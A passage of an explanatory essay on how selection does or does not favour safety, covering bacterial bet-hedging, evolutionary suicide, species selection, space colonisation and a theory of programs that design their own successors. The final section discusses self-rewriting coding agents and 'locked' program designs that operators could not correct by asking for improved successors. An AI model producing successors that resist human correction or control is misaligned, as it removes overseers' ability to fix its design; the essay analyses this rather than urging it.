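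To test whether switching had let the bacteria survive, the team put one of the two strains through the same regime but ignored the variants it produced by switching. New types drove it extinct every time, so it had not survived just by growing faster. The strain differed from its original ancestor by nine mutations. The last one caused the switching, but it improved growth only in bacteria that already had the earlier mutations. When the team repeated one round, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts starting from the strain's immediate ancestor and in none of 138 starting from the original ancestor.

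These conditions were about as favourable to bet-hedging as an experimenter could make them. The disaster struck in every round, so types that couldn't switch never had a long quiet period in which to take over. Founding each round from a single colony also removed competition from faster-growing bacteria that didn't switch, which Beaumont and colleagues say would otherwise have eliminated the switching strain. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) reports that in later simulations switching spread under less strict versions of both rules, even when it slowed growth. The experiment shows that selection can prepare a lineage for repeated disasters, but it gives no reason to expect that selection will prepare one for a disaster that comes once in a thousand generations.

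### Evolutionary suicide

In the safe and risky example, the disaster comes from outside and the careless type fails to prepare for it. Selection can also create the disaster. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, define evolutionary suicide as a process in which a viable population adapts in a way that leaves it unable to persist.

A model by Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, shows how this works. Consumers live on a resource that can't sustain itself once it becomes too scarce. A rare mutant that harvests with intensity s′ grows at the rate

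r = es′N − m − kC

where N is the amount of the resource, C the number of consumers, e the efficiency with which they turn food into offspring, m their natural death rate, and k the strength of direct competition between them. N and C depend on what everyone else is doing, so the mutant can't change them by itself. Its growth therefore always rises with s′, and greedier consumers always replace more restrained ones.

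Each replacement leaves less of the resource. At first the population settles at a new balance each time, but that balance moves closer to the level below which the resource collapses. When it reaches that level, a stable population is no longer possible, and the resource and its consumers disappear. No consumer gains by holding back before this happens, because its rivals would eat what it left.

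Gyllenberg and Parvinen build on an earlier finding that evolutionary suicide requires a sudden collapse, rather than a smooth decline to nothing. A rough explanation is that the last members of a smoothly shrinking population would live in an almost empty world, where a type that could sustain itself would outgrow one that barely could, so selection would keep the population from dying out. Gyllenberg and Parvinen add conditions that determine when a sudden collapse does lead to suicide. They also show that suicide can't happen in one common class of models in which individuals differ by age, so competition alone doesn't guarantee it.

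The clearest experimental evidence comes from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes how tens of thousands of starving cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into hardy spores and most of the others die. Some mutants make few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group. These cheaters become more common whenever the population starves, and as they do, the group makes fewer spores. In laboratory experiments, they have spread quickly and sometimes caused large population crashes and even extinction. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer's 2003 experiments on this bacterium as a case of evolutionary suicide.

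Fiegna and Velicer also found extinctions among strains that weren't cheaters. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* (2005), they paired nine strains from distant places, each of which made spores well on its own. In most pairs, the strains harmed each other, and some mixed populations died out. This is weaker evidence for evolutionary suicide because the experiment combined strains with separate histories, whereas the theory concerns what selection does to a population from within.

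A population may look healthy while becoming less likely to survive stress. In an experiment with yeast, some cells broke down sugar for the whole colony, and cheaters consumed the product without contributing. Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* reports that colonies with cheaters were less likely to survive stress. The researchers were surprised that these colonies were about as large as those without cheaters, so counting cells alone would not have revealed the difference in survival.

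It is unclear how common evolutionary suicide is outside the laboratory. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models but that empirical researchers have given it little attention. Extinct populations are also hard to study, and other populations may have moved into their former habitats.

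### Can foresight or records replace the missing selection?

Selection can't prepare a population for a disaster that hasn't happened yet, but an agent that can reason might prepare for one. An agent that inherits records could also learn from a disaster that happened many generations ago.

A recorded warning has to last until the next disaster. At the error rate in Hintze's lineage of small language models, a warning would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations unaltered, so decay need not be the main difficulty for a disaster that occurs about once in that time.

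The records may also be misleading. Every surviving lineage of the risky type has a history without a total disaster, whether the chance of one is 1 per cent or one in a million, because a total disaster would have ended the lineage. The safe type's records contain evidence of the risk, since its members lived through disasters that killed their rivals. Risky agents can learn from that evidence only if information passes between lineages, and it may be lost once the safe type has died out.

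Even an agent with perfect knowledge won't be cautious unless it has a suitable goal. An agent that wants as many copies as possible in the next generation should take the risk, since 2.178 is more than 2. It has a reason to be careful only if it gives enough weight to the survival of its lineage or type over many generations. If some agents care about this and others don't, the careful ones still multiply more slowly, so the earlier calculation still applies.

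Foresight helps most when it lets agents take precautions with little loss of growth. Suppose a recognisable sign precedes every disaster and appears in one generation out of 50, half the time as a false alarm. Agents that know the sign can multiply by 2.2 in ordinary generations and by 2 when they see it and take precautions. Their long-run growth factor is about 2.196. A careless type that ignores the sign gains less than 0.2 per cent on them per generation, so it needs about 4,800 generations to take over, during which about 48 disasters should strike. Selection then preserves the response to the sign, even though it wouldn't reliably preserve constant caution.

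Imperfect warnings bring back part of the problem. If one disaster in ten comes without warning, agents that rely on warnings will displace constantly cautious agents in about 99 generations, and there is a 91 per cent chance that no unannounced disaster will happen before then. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* finds that unreliable warnings can favour types in which some members protect themselves without any warning, so that the type survives an occasional unannounced disaster. But selection can maintain this unprompted protection only if unannounced disasters are frequent enough.

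Agents that foresee the outcome could instead restrain the risky type. In the original example, removing about 9 per cent of risky agents each generation would cancel their advantage. But if restraining them takes effort, safe agents that leave the work to others will multiply faster than those that do it. The willingness to restrain risky agents can then disappear during a long period without a disaster, just as the precautions did.

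## Selection between whole populations and civilisations

Within one population, careless agents can displace careful ones during a long quiet period, and the next disaster leaves no survivors. If there are many separate populations, careful agents may survive elsewhere and resettle the empty places.

Suppose 100 islands each hold the mixed population of 10,000 safe and risky agents from the earlier example, and disasters strike the islands independently. On about 38 islands, the risky type takes over and everyone eventually dies. On the other 62, some safe agents survive, and they can send settlers to the empty islands. If there is only one island, nobody can resettle it, and selection has no differences between populations to act on.

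The islands also have to be fairly isolated. Suppose careful populations never die out, careless ones last 100 generations on average, and settlers from a random surviving island refill each empty one. Careless populations still spread if each sends out enough migrants to take over more than one careful island in that time.

### Nightshades that cannot fertilise themselves

In species selection, a trait spreads because species that have it split more often or die out less often. One of the best-known cases is the nightshade family, which includes potatoes and tomatoes. Many nightshades are self-incompatible, meaning that a plant rejects its own pollen. Mutations often destroy this ability, and the mutants have an immediate advantage because they can reproduce without a mate.

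Goldberg and colleagues (2010), in *Species Selection Maintains Self-Incompatibility*, estimated how quickly self-incompatible and self-compatible species multiply. Self-incompatible species had the higher net rate (new species minus extinctions) because they died out less often. UC San Diego's *Nightshades' Mating Habits Strike Uneasy Evolutionary Balance* (2010) describes the result as a short-term benefit to individuals set against the long-term survival of species.

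Let self-incompatible species multiply at a net rate r₁ and self-fertile ones at r₂, and let q be the rate at which self-incompatible species turn self-fertile. Self-incompatibility lasts if

r₁ − q > r₂

With hypothetical rates of 0.10 for r₁, 0.02 for r₂ and 0.03 for q, self-incompatible species settle at about 63 per cent of the total. If q rises to 0.09, their share shrinks towards zero, even though they still die out less often. Selection between species can therefore preserve a safer trait only if selection within species doesn't destroy it too quickly.

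The estimates come from the family tree of living species, without counting extinct ones. *Extinction in Phylogenetics and Biogeography* explains that this is possible because speciation and extinction leave different marks on the tree's branching pattern. But in 2015 Emma Goldberg, who had led the nightshade study, and Daniel Rabosky showed that the statistical method often finds effects for traits that have none. The nightshades are good evidence that species selection can work this way, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

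### Do lineages grow safer with age?

If extinction removes vulnerable lineages, old lineages should be less likely to die out than young ones. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that age makes no difference. The report drew on the durations of 25,000 groups of organisms, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Van Valen's explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that a species' competitors and enemies keep evolving too, so its improvements only let it keep up. In *Taxonomic survivorship curves*, Van Valen later accepted only one criticism of this finding as valid and relevant, that the original analysis had included slightly too much poor data.

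Žliobaitė (2024) tested the law on fossil mammals in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*. If the risk of extinction is constant, the share of species that reach each age forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The lines were close to straight for the six largest orders. Among human relatives, however, older species appeared to be at greater risk, but there are few fossils, and the result depends partly on how finely researchers divide them into species.

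Marine animals don't fit the law as well, because their older genera (groups of related species) survive extinctions more often than younger ones. This could happen even if no genus becomes safer. Suppose half of all genera have a 20 per cent risk of extinction per period and half have a 5 per cent risk. The average risk starts at 12.5 per cent. After ten periods, about 11 per cent of the high-risk genera and 60 per cent of the low-risk ones remain, so the average risk among survivors is 7.3 per cent.

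Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) found in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* that this effect can account for most of the pattern. They gave each simulated genus a fixed toughness, multiplied it by a random luck factor at each extinction, and removed as many of the lowest-scoring genera as had disappeared in reality. The model's only adjustable parameter was the amount of luck, and it explained about 64 per cent of the variation in survival rates. Letting toughness rise or fall steadily with age hardly improved the fit, and the best-fitting rate of change was close to zero. The test could detect only a general trend, so individual lineages may still have grown safer.

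A long record of survival can even be a sign of greater risk when conditions change. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found no effect of age on insect extinctions in stable periods, but older lineages were at greater risk during the mass extinction about 252 million years ago. The researchers speculate that these lineages had adapted to the conditions before the crisis. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports that older dinosaur species were also more likely to die out during the group's last ten million years.

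### Selection by persistence

The evolutionary biologist W. Ford Doolittle has proposed that natural selection doesn't need reproduction. His *Natural Selection Through Survival Alone, and the Possibility of Gaia* (2014) concerns the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things help keep the Earth habitable. Critics object that selection can't have produced such a system, because there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring. Doolittle replies that if things differ in how well they last, traits that promote survival will become more common among those that remain. Things that last also have more time to acquire more such traits.

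Suppose that 1,000 planets have life, and that life on each has a 50 per cent risk of extinction per period. On each planet where life survives, evolution has a 10 per cent chance per period of producing, by accident, a safeguard that cuts the risk to 10 per cent. After ten periods, life remains on about 39 planets, and 99 per cent of these have the safeguard. If life had never died out anywhere, only 65 per cent of planets would have the safeguard.

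The usual objection is that this is only sorting, as when hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach without evolving. In Doolittle's defence, the safeguard does cause the survival, and the result counts as selection under the Price equation, with a fitness of 1 for survivors and 0 for the rest.

The objection is stronger if it concerns what happens next. Only 39 planets are left, and if each has a 10 per cent chance per period of acquiring a second safeguard, about four will do so in the next period. If living planets could seed empty ones, there might again be 1,000, nearly all with the first safeguard, and about 100 would acquire the second. Selection by persistence can make safe things more common among survivors, but it is poor at building up safety step by step because, unlike reproduction, it does not replace lost candidates with copies of the successful ones.

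### Settlements that found other settlements

Settlements can reproduce as well as persist. Let each settlement found new ones at rate b per year and die at rate d per year. Let q be the probability that a settlement and all its descendants eventually die out. The next event in its history is its death, with probability d/(b + d), or the founding of a second settlement, with probability b/(b + d). In the second case, two independent lineages must die out, which has probability q². Therefore

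q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b. The second applies when b is greater than d. Otherwise extinction is certain. For n independent settlements, the probability that all their lineages eventually die out is

(d/b)ⁿ

Suppose b is 0.02 and d is 0.01, so that a settlement lasts 100 years on average and founds a new one every 50 years. A single settlement's lineage has a 50 per cent chance of eventually dying out. With ten settlements, the chance that every lineage dies out is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. Nearly all the risk of extinction comes early, while there are few settlements.

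The formula assumes that there is always room for more settlements and that they die independently. The second assumption is false if a single disaster can destroy every settlement. If such a disaster happens once in 10,000 years on average, the chance of one within 1,000 years is about 10 per cent, whether there are ten settlements or ten million. Over 50,000 years the chance is more than 99 per cent, and extinction is eventually certain.

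The lineage can avoid this fate only if the shared risk keeps falling. If the risk starts at one in 10,000 per year and halves every 500 years, perhaps because the settlements are moving farther apart, the chance that such a disaster never happens is about 93 per cent.

However, the philosopher Émile Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory in a Nautilus essay to argue that colonising space could make human extinction more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply, calls Torres's picture of conflict largely flawed, but accepts that planners should take seriously the risk of great suffering in space. In terms of the formula, the dispute is partly over whether colonies would be far enough apart for their deaths to be independent, or would endanger each other.

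### How speed substitutes for safety

While there is room, the expected number of settlements grows at the rate b − d, so founding settlements faster has the same effect on growth as losing them more slowly. The table compares three hypothetical types.

| Type | Founding rate (b) | Death rate (d) | Growth rate (b − d) | Chance that one settlement's lineage dies out | The same for ten settlements |
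|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Original | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Reckless | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 67% | 1.7% |

A careful settlement lasts 1,000 years on average and a reckless one 25, but the reckless type grows faster. If both types start with equal numbers and have unlimited room, the reckless type should outnumber the careful one by about 22,000 to 1 after 10,000 years. The reckless type is more likely to die out entirely, but this risk matters mainly at the start and is less than 2 per cent with ten settlements.

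Safety can also raise a type's growth rate only until no danger remains, while founding settlements faster has no such limit. If the careful type eliminated every remaining danger, its growth rate would rise by only 0.001, which would bring it level with the reckless type. Founding settlements 5 per cent faster would raise its growth rate by the same amount.

The spread of farming may be a historical example of selection favouring growth over wellbeing. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers but could feed more people from the same land. Their larger numbers helped them win fights over territory, so farming spread even though most people would probably not have chosen it.

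Selection changes when space runs out. If settlers can take only empty sites, each type needs a certain share of sites to be empty to replace its losses. That share is d/b, which is two thirds for the reckless type and 5 per cent for the careful one. Careful settlers can therefore spread through a region full of reckless settlers, where many sites are empty at any time, but reckless settlers can't spread among careful ones. An open frontier favours the type with the largest difference between b and d, which is the reckless type in this example. A full region favours the type with the largest ratio of b to d, which is the careful type. If settlers can take occupied sites by force, careful settlers may lose their protection against reckless ones.

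### Hanson's frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) develops the frontier case in detail. He imagines colonists who launch "seeds" towards "oases" such as stars, grow there, and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. The colonists differ in their values, and nobody controls them all. They choose how long to stay, how many seeds to send, how fast and far the seeds travel, and how well to protect them. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are those whose strategy moves them outwards fastest.

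If an oasis launches N seeds and one in A survives the flight, the number of new colonies per old colony is

G = N/A

Hanson shows that G, the average number of seeds from each oasis that survive, must equal 1 at a stable frontier. Suppose colonists launch 1,000 seeds and two survive. Rivals who left earlier with fewer seeds, or flew farther and lost more of them, could still replace themselves and would pull ahead. Selection continues until colonists have traded all their spare growth for speed.

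A lineage that replaces itself exactly once on average has no margin for losses, like a settlement with b equal to d. As long as chance affects how many seeds survive, every such lineage will eventually die out or fall behind. The frontier can continue because there are very many lineages, but selection there doesn't favour those that lower their own risk of extinction.

Selection favours tougher seeds because they help colonists travel faster. If one plain seed in a trillion survives the flight, halving the danger at every point raises the chance of survival to one in a million. A colony should then be willing to devote as many resources to a million tough seeds as to a trillion plain ones.

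The model leaves out dangers that affect a whole region, such as a burst of gamma rays or a collision with another civilisation's wave of colonists. Hanson argues that colonists can treat the loss of any one seed as unimportant because many distant seeds carry the same design, but this reasoning is doubtful when one disaster can hit many seeds at once. If such disasters were common, a slower type that could survive them might do better.

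Hanson wrote partly in reply to astronomers who expected restrained civilisations to be more likely to survive. Michael Papagiannis had argued that only civilisations that gave up continuous material growth would survive reaching its limits. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with weapons before colonising much of the galaxy.

The two kinds of selection could operate one after the other. While a civilisation has only one planet, a war can end it, so those that settle other star systems may be unusually peaceful. But this filter acts only on the founders. If their colonies develop different values, the fastest-expanding ones can still take over the frontier, and a war on one planet would no longer necessarily end the lineage. Sagan and Newman's conclusion therefore requires peaceful values to persist, with very few exceptions, across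 many generations of colonies.

Hanson's conclusion depends just as heavily on the absence of coordination. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that the mix of strategies among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The outcome also depends on where the competitors start. If two civilisations expand from distant origins and one moves at 99 per cent of the other's speed, the slower one fills about 97 per cent as much space in the same time. Within a single wave, the same difference in speed is decisive, because the faster colonists eventually reach every new oasis first.

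Speed also need not mean giving up other values permanently. Assadi describes an argument that groups could compete hard until they are safe from rivals, then pursue what they really want. This works only if their values survive the competition.

### Bostrom's case for a single authority

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) focuses more on what kind of agent survives than on extinction. In one scenario, people copy their minds into computers and buy specialised modules to perform more and more of their mental functions, until nothing conscious remains. In another, workers are still conscious but have given up play, art and friendship because those who work constantly leave more copies of themselves. Bostrom does not predict either scenario, but argues that we have no good reason to rule out such outcomes, since selection need not favour what we value.

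Agents that value such things could try to prevent fitness-maximising rivals from arising. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate copying mistakes, but agents could still change their values as they learn, grow or combine modules. Some people today would probably also choose to make as many copies of themselves as possible. The alternative is to change what selection rewards, for example by taxing harmful strategies and subsidising valuable ones.

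Such a policy can fail if only one region adopts it. That region becomes less productive and the others eventually outgrow it, so selection reappears between regions. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level and no outside competitors, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful machine. Bostrom adds in *What is a Singleton?* that a moral code could also be a singleton if it spread everywhere and enforced itself.

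Assadi questions whether a singleton is the only solution. Separate powers might make binding agreements, perhaps using technology to verify each other's intentions. A strong advantage for defenders would also let a group ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands, for example, kept their way of life before ships could reach them because farmers had no means of attacking them. Assadi argues that we should be very confident of avoiding a future shaped by competition only if we are very confident that there will be a singleton, binding agreements or a strong advantage for defenders. Someone who gave each of the three a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had failed, would have to accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance of such a future.

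It is also unclear how a singleton could govern colonies that are light years apart. Bostrom suggests building a desire to obey the singleton's basic laws into every coloniser and its descendants, and delaying expansion until this is reliable. Colonisers would then have to pass on this one goal almost perfectly while everything else they learn keeps changing.

Bostrom acknowledges a more serious objection, that an oppressive singleton could become global and permanent. The settlement calculation adds a related problem. A singleton can reduce some shared risks, such as war, but if it makes a fatal mistake everywhere at once, no independent population remains to replace it, so selection between civilisations can't correct the mistake. A singleton therefore has to identify its dangers in advance, whereas separate populations can survive because they differ in ways nobody planned. A singleton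 could keep some of this protection by letting regions follow different policies, as long as none could overturn its basic laws.

### What survival shows

A civilisation can last a long time through luck alone, so it may be wrong to conclude from its survival that selection has made it safe. If 1,000 civilisations each have a 50 per cent risk of extinction per century, about one will still exist after ten centuries, and its risk in the next century will still be 50 per cent.

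Bostrom argues that life's survival on Earth doesn't show that life usually does well. Even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, anyone able to ask about it would live on one of the remaining planets and see a long history of success.

How much survivors can learn depends on the question. In the earlier example of fragile and sturdy lineages, 85 per cent of those that last ten periods are sturdy, so a survivor that knows about the mixture can reasonably think it is probably sturdy. But a survivor that knows only that lineages are either all sturdy or all fragile can't tell which from its own record, just as the risky agents that had never seen a total disaster couldn't learn their risk from theirs. If there are enough lineages for some to survive in either case, Bostrom's reasoning implies that the survivor should not change its estimate of which is true.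 Some philosophers disagree, because they think our existence favours theories on which there are more observers.

Selection for safety requires sturdy survivors to start new lineages that inherit their sturdiness. If records of extinct lineages exist, the table shows how to distinguish this selection from other explanations.

| Explanation | Were survivors safer than the others from the start? | Are newly founded lineages safer than earlier ones were? |
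|---|---|---|
| Luck | No | No |
| Removal of fragile lineages, without inheritance | Yes | No |
| Selection for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Lineages learn to be safer | Not necessarily | Only if they inherit what others learned |

In Tikhonov and colleagues' model, new genera in every period draw their toughness from the same distribution, so they don't inherit it from earlier genera. The model still reproduces most of the fossil pattern, because fragile genera die out. The survival of old genera therefore isn't evidence of selection for safety, though the model doesn't rule it out, because the team didn't test a version in which new genera inherited toughness. A civilisation that knows of no others can't even compare itself with those that died out, because it has no record of them.

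## Systems that design their own successors

In the models so far, offspring have resembled their parents, apart from mutations and whatever the parents learned. Harris's theory of programs that write their own successors drops this assumption.

### An endless tree of programs

The theory starts from a single program. In each generation, every program proposes successors, so the possible programs form a tree that branches for ever. No program appears in the tree twice. Harris considers this realistic because there are so many possible programs. The number of possible files of up to a terabyte has more than two trillion digits.

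Two quantities determine how the population changes. Qₙₘ is the probability that program m proposes program n, and it depends only on the program and the computer that runs it. A program's fitness, f, is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to its successors. They might base this on how well the program does a job, or on their impression of it after a conversation. If yₘ is the amount of program m in one generation, the amount of its successor n in the next is

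yₙ = Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ

A program with a fitness of 2 that proposes one successor with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3 leaves 1.4 of the first and 0.6 of the second. People can refuse to run a successor, but they can't choose what a program proposes. Harris assumes that people will control the hardware at least at first, though how long they would keep control is disputed.

### Lineage exponents

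Fitness measures only how much a program contributes to the next generation. To measure its long-run success, let Zₙ(s) be the size of program n's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. The program's lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

The exponent is the constant growth factor that would give the lineage the same long-run growth. Each generation, the lineage's size is multiplied by the average fitness of its current members, so the exponent is the geometric mean of those averages over time.

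Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Program B has a fitness of 0.5, but its descendants have a fitness of 1.3. After one generation, A's lineage is six times as large as B's. From the twelfth generation onwards, B's lineage is larger, and A's share of the population then shrinks towards zero.

Harris illustrates the idea with a tree in which each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The first program has a fitness of 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The change in fitness then halves at each step, to 0.25, 0.125, and so on. No program reaches a fitness of 2, but a lineage that improves at every step gets arbitrarily close. In this tree, a program's lineage exponent equals the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. The table shows the four programs in the second generation.

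| How the program arose | Fitness | Lineage exponent | Share of generation 2 | Its lineage's share of generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two improvements | 1.75 | 2 | 37.5% | 63% |
| Improvement, then setback | 1.25 | 1.5 | 37.5% | 32% |
| Setback, then improvement | 0.75 | 1 | 12.5% | 4% |
| Two setbacks | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.4% |

The first two programs start with equal shares. All descendants of the second program have a fitness above 1, so its lineage would keep growing if there were room. But its share still falls towards zero because the first program's lineage grows faster.

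A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. A branch whose exponent drops below the original program's eventually loses its whole share of the population, a process Harris calls winnowing. In the example, winnowing removes every branch that has ever had a setback.

Exponents don't always determine which lineage survives. One of two lineages with the same exponent can still die out if its fitness is always slightly lower and catches up only gradually. If fitness alternates between high and low phases that keep getting longer, the exponent may not exist, and a lineage can repeatedly come close to vanishing and then recover.

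### Does early fitness predict which lineages last?

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a real system that resembles the model. Coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system archives the resulting agents. It chooses parents roughly in proportion to their scores on a coding benchmark, while favouring those with fewer children. The procedure that suggests improvements is fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents modify that procedure too, which brings the system closer to a tree in which each program determines what it proposes.

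Choosing parents by score makes sense only if high-scoring agents have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is only weakly true. Estimates based on an agent's own score had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with the best result among its descendants. For an estimate that pooled the results of descendants already tested, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.78 on two benchmarks when estimates based on more tests were given more weight.

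Wang and colleagues then used the pooled estimate to choose parents. Starting from an agent that solved 24 of 60 tasks, their method found one that solved 34, while the older method found one that solved 32. A difference of two tasks is weak evidence of a better agent, though the new method also used less than half the computing time. In both cases, the agents rewrote only the software around a language model, not the model itself.

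Bacteria can show the same mismatch. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived bacteria from the 500th generation of a long-running experiment. Two clones carried mutations that later took over the population, yet they were 6.3 per cent less fit than two clones whose lineages died out. At that disadvantage, the eventual winners should have disappeared within about 350 generations.

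To check whether the winners had just been lucky, the team restarted evolution ten times from each clone. After 883 generations, descendants of the eventual winners were on average about 2.1 per cent fitter than descendants of the losers. The losers had an early mutation that gave them an initial gain but removed most or all of the benefit of a valuable later mutation.

Early fitness is often a good guide to long-term success. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made more than 300 yeast strains compete for up to about 720 generations. Every strain that was still common at the end had started in the top 5 per cent for fitness. The potential to improve seems to matter mainly between rivals of similar fitness, at least when each mutation changes little. A program that redesigns itself can change much more in one generation,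 so its current fitness may be a poorer guide to how its descendants will do.

### Why fitness need not rise

Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that, without mutation, selection never lowers a population's average fitness. The increase per generation equals the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. If half a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises to 2.5.

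This is only the selection term of the Price equation. If every successor in the example were 30 per cent less fit than its parent, the average would fall to 1.75, even though the fitter programs left three times as many successors. Harris gives an extreme case in which each program proposes only one possible successor, which is always less fit. There are then no alternatives to select from, and fitness can fall to zero.

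A capable program might design a worse successor because, as Harris points out, a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards long-term success. It might also misjudge how well its design will work.

### Survival of the flattest

Random mutation can also stop the fittest type from winning. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each position is a possible design and the height there is that design's fitness. A type on a tall, narrow peak multiplies quickly, but most of its mutants are much less fit. A type on a lower, flatter hill multiplies more slowly, but its mutants are nearly as fit as it is. If mutations are frequent, the type on the flatter hill can win, which is known as survival of the flattest.

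*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives a rule for the case where every mutation is either harmless or fatal. A type's growth rate is its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that are viable. Suppose type A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as type B, but a tenth of A's mutations are harmless and a fifth of B's are. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, A grows at 1.5 × 0.55, or 0.825, and B at 0.6. If all offspring carry one, A grows at 0.15 and B at 0.2. B grows faster than A when more than about 91 per cent of offspring carry a mutation.

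Harris derives a formula for the case where mutations have effects of every size:

λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Here f_max is the height of the peak, d is the number of traits that can mutate, and ν is the squared ratio of typical mutation size to peak width. With two traits, a peak of height 2 gives a growth factor of 1.22 if the typical mutation is half the peak's width. A peak of height 1.5 gives 1.36 if the typical mutation is a tenth of its width, so selection favours the lower peak.

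Wilke and Adami describe their group's 2001 experiment with digital organisms, which are self-copying programs in the Avida world. The team evolved 40 strains for 1,000 generations at both a low and a high mutation rate, then chose the 12 pairs whose copying speeds differed most. In every pair, the strain from the low-mutation environment copied itself at least 50 per cent faster. It won when mutations were rare but went extinct when they were frequent. In two pairs, the strain that went extinct at the high mutation rate copied itself more than ten times as fast as its competitor.

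Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed the effect. But when they varied the starting conditions, the flatter strain began to win at an average of about 2.0 mutations per copy, up from about 1.4, and one pair showed no clear pattern. RNA viruses usually have about one mutation per copy or fewer, so it was doubtful that the effect would occur in them naturally.

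Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. One multiplied faster, but harmful mutations damaged it about seven times as much on average. The faster population won under ordinary conditions, but the other, which was more robust to mutations, won when the team raised the mutation rate with enough of a chemical that causes mutations. A second chemical also shifted the advantage towards the robust population.

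The effect also occurs outside living things and Avida. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, fatal mutations became rarer as self-copying neural networks evolved at a high mutation rate.

A program that designs its successors faces a similar problem if its designs often fail. Suppose one program earns enough resources for two successors, but 60 per cent of its designs fail, while another earns enough for 1.5 and only 10 per cent of its designs fail. If each program's descendants match it in both respects, the first lineage shrinks to 0.8 times its size each generation, while the second grows to 1.35 times its size.

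### Locked copies

Unlike a virus, a program can avoid this problem by copying itself exactly. Harris defines a locked copy as one that has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. η-locking holds if every program has at least a fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself.

The copy has to be locked because a single faithful copy isn't enough. Suppose η is 0.1 and a program has a fitness of 2. If each generation has only a 10 per cent chance of producing a successor at least as fit as its parent, the part of the lineage sure to keep its fitness shrinks to 0.2 times its size each generation. A locked line loses 90 per cent of its successors only at the first step, then doubles every generation.

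Let f* be the highest fitness that any program in the tree reaches or approaches. Harris proves that if η-locking holds and f* is finite, average fitness converges to f*. The proof divides the population into two groups. For example, if f* is 2 and η is 0.1, one group contains all locked programs with fitness above 1.9, and the other contains the rest.

The second group can't grow by more than a factor of 1.9 per generation. Its members with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't exceed that rate. Any fitter member must be unlocked, so at least a tenth of its successors join the first group, leaving at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 in the second. The first group never loses members to the second, and it contains at least one locked line that grows by a factor of more than 1.9, so it comes to make up nearly all of the population. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so nearly all programs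 end up with a fitness close to 2.

Locking thus reverses survival of the flattest. Even if 90 per cent of its successors are failed designs, a program on the narrowest peak can still outcompete the others, as long as the remaining 10 per cent are locked copies. Eventually, nearly the whole population stops changing its design. Something similar happened to some of Hintze's tiny language models, which lost the ability to mutate.

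### What locking preserves

Locking preserves a design but doesn't protect any particular instance. In the earlier formula λ = s + cB, the survival term s is zero here because each program runs for one generation before its successors replace it. An instance that escaped deletion but made no copies would remain one program, while a locked design with a fitness of 2 would double its number of copies every generation. People could easily shut down those copies one at a time, but they couldn't correct the design by asking a copy for an improved successor.

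Harris assumes that programs make locked copies and doesn't show that selection would produce the ability to make them. The ability could be an advantage, though, because a locked line guarantees that a program's lineage exponent is at least as high as its own fitness, however badly its other successors turn out. Operators could also create a similar effect by keeping an exact copy of every program in the competition.

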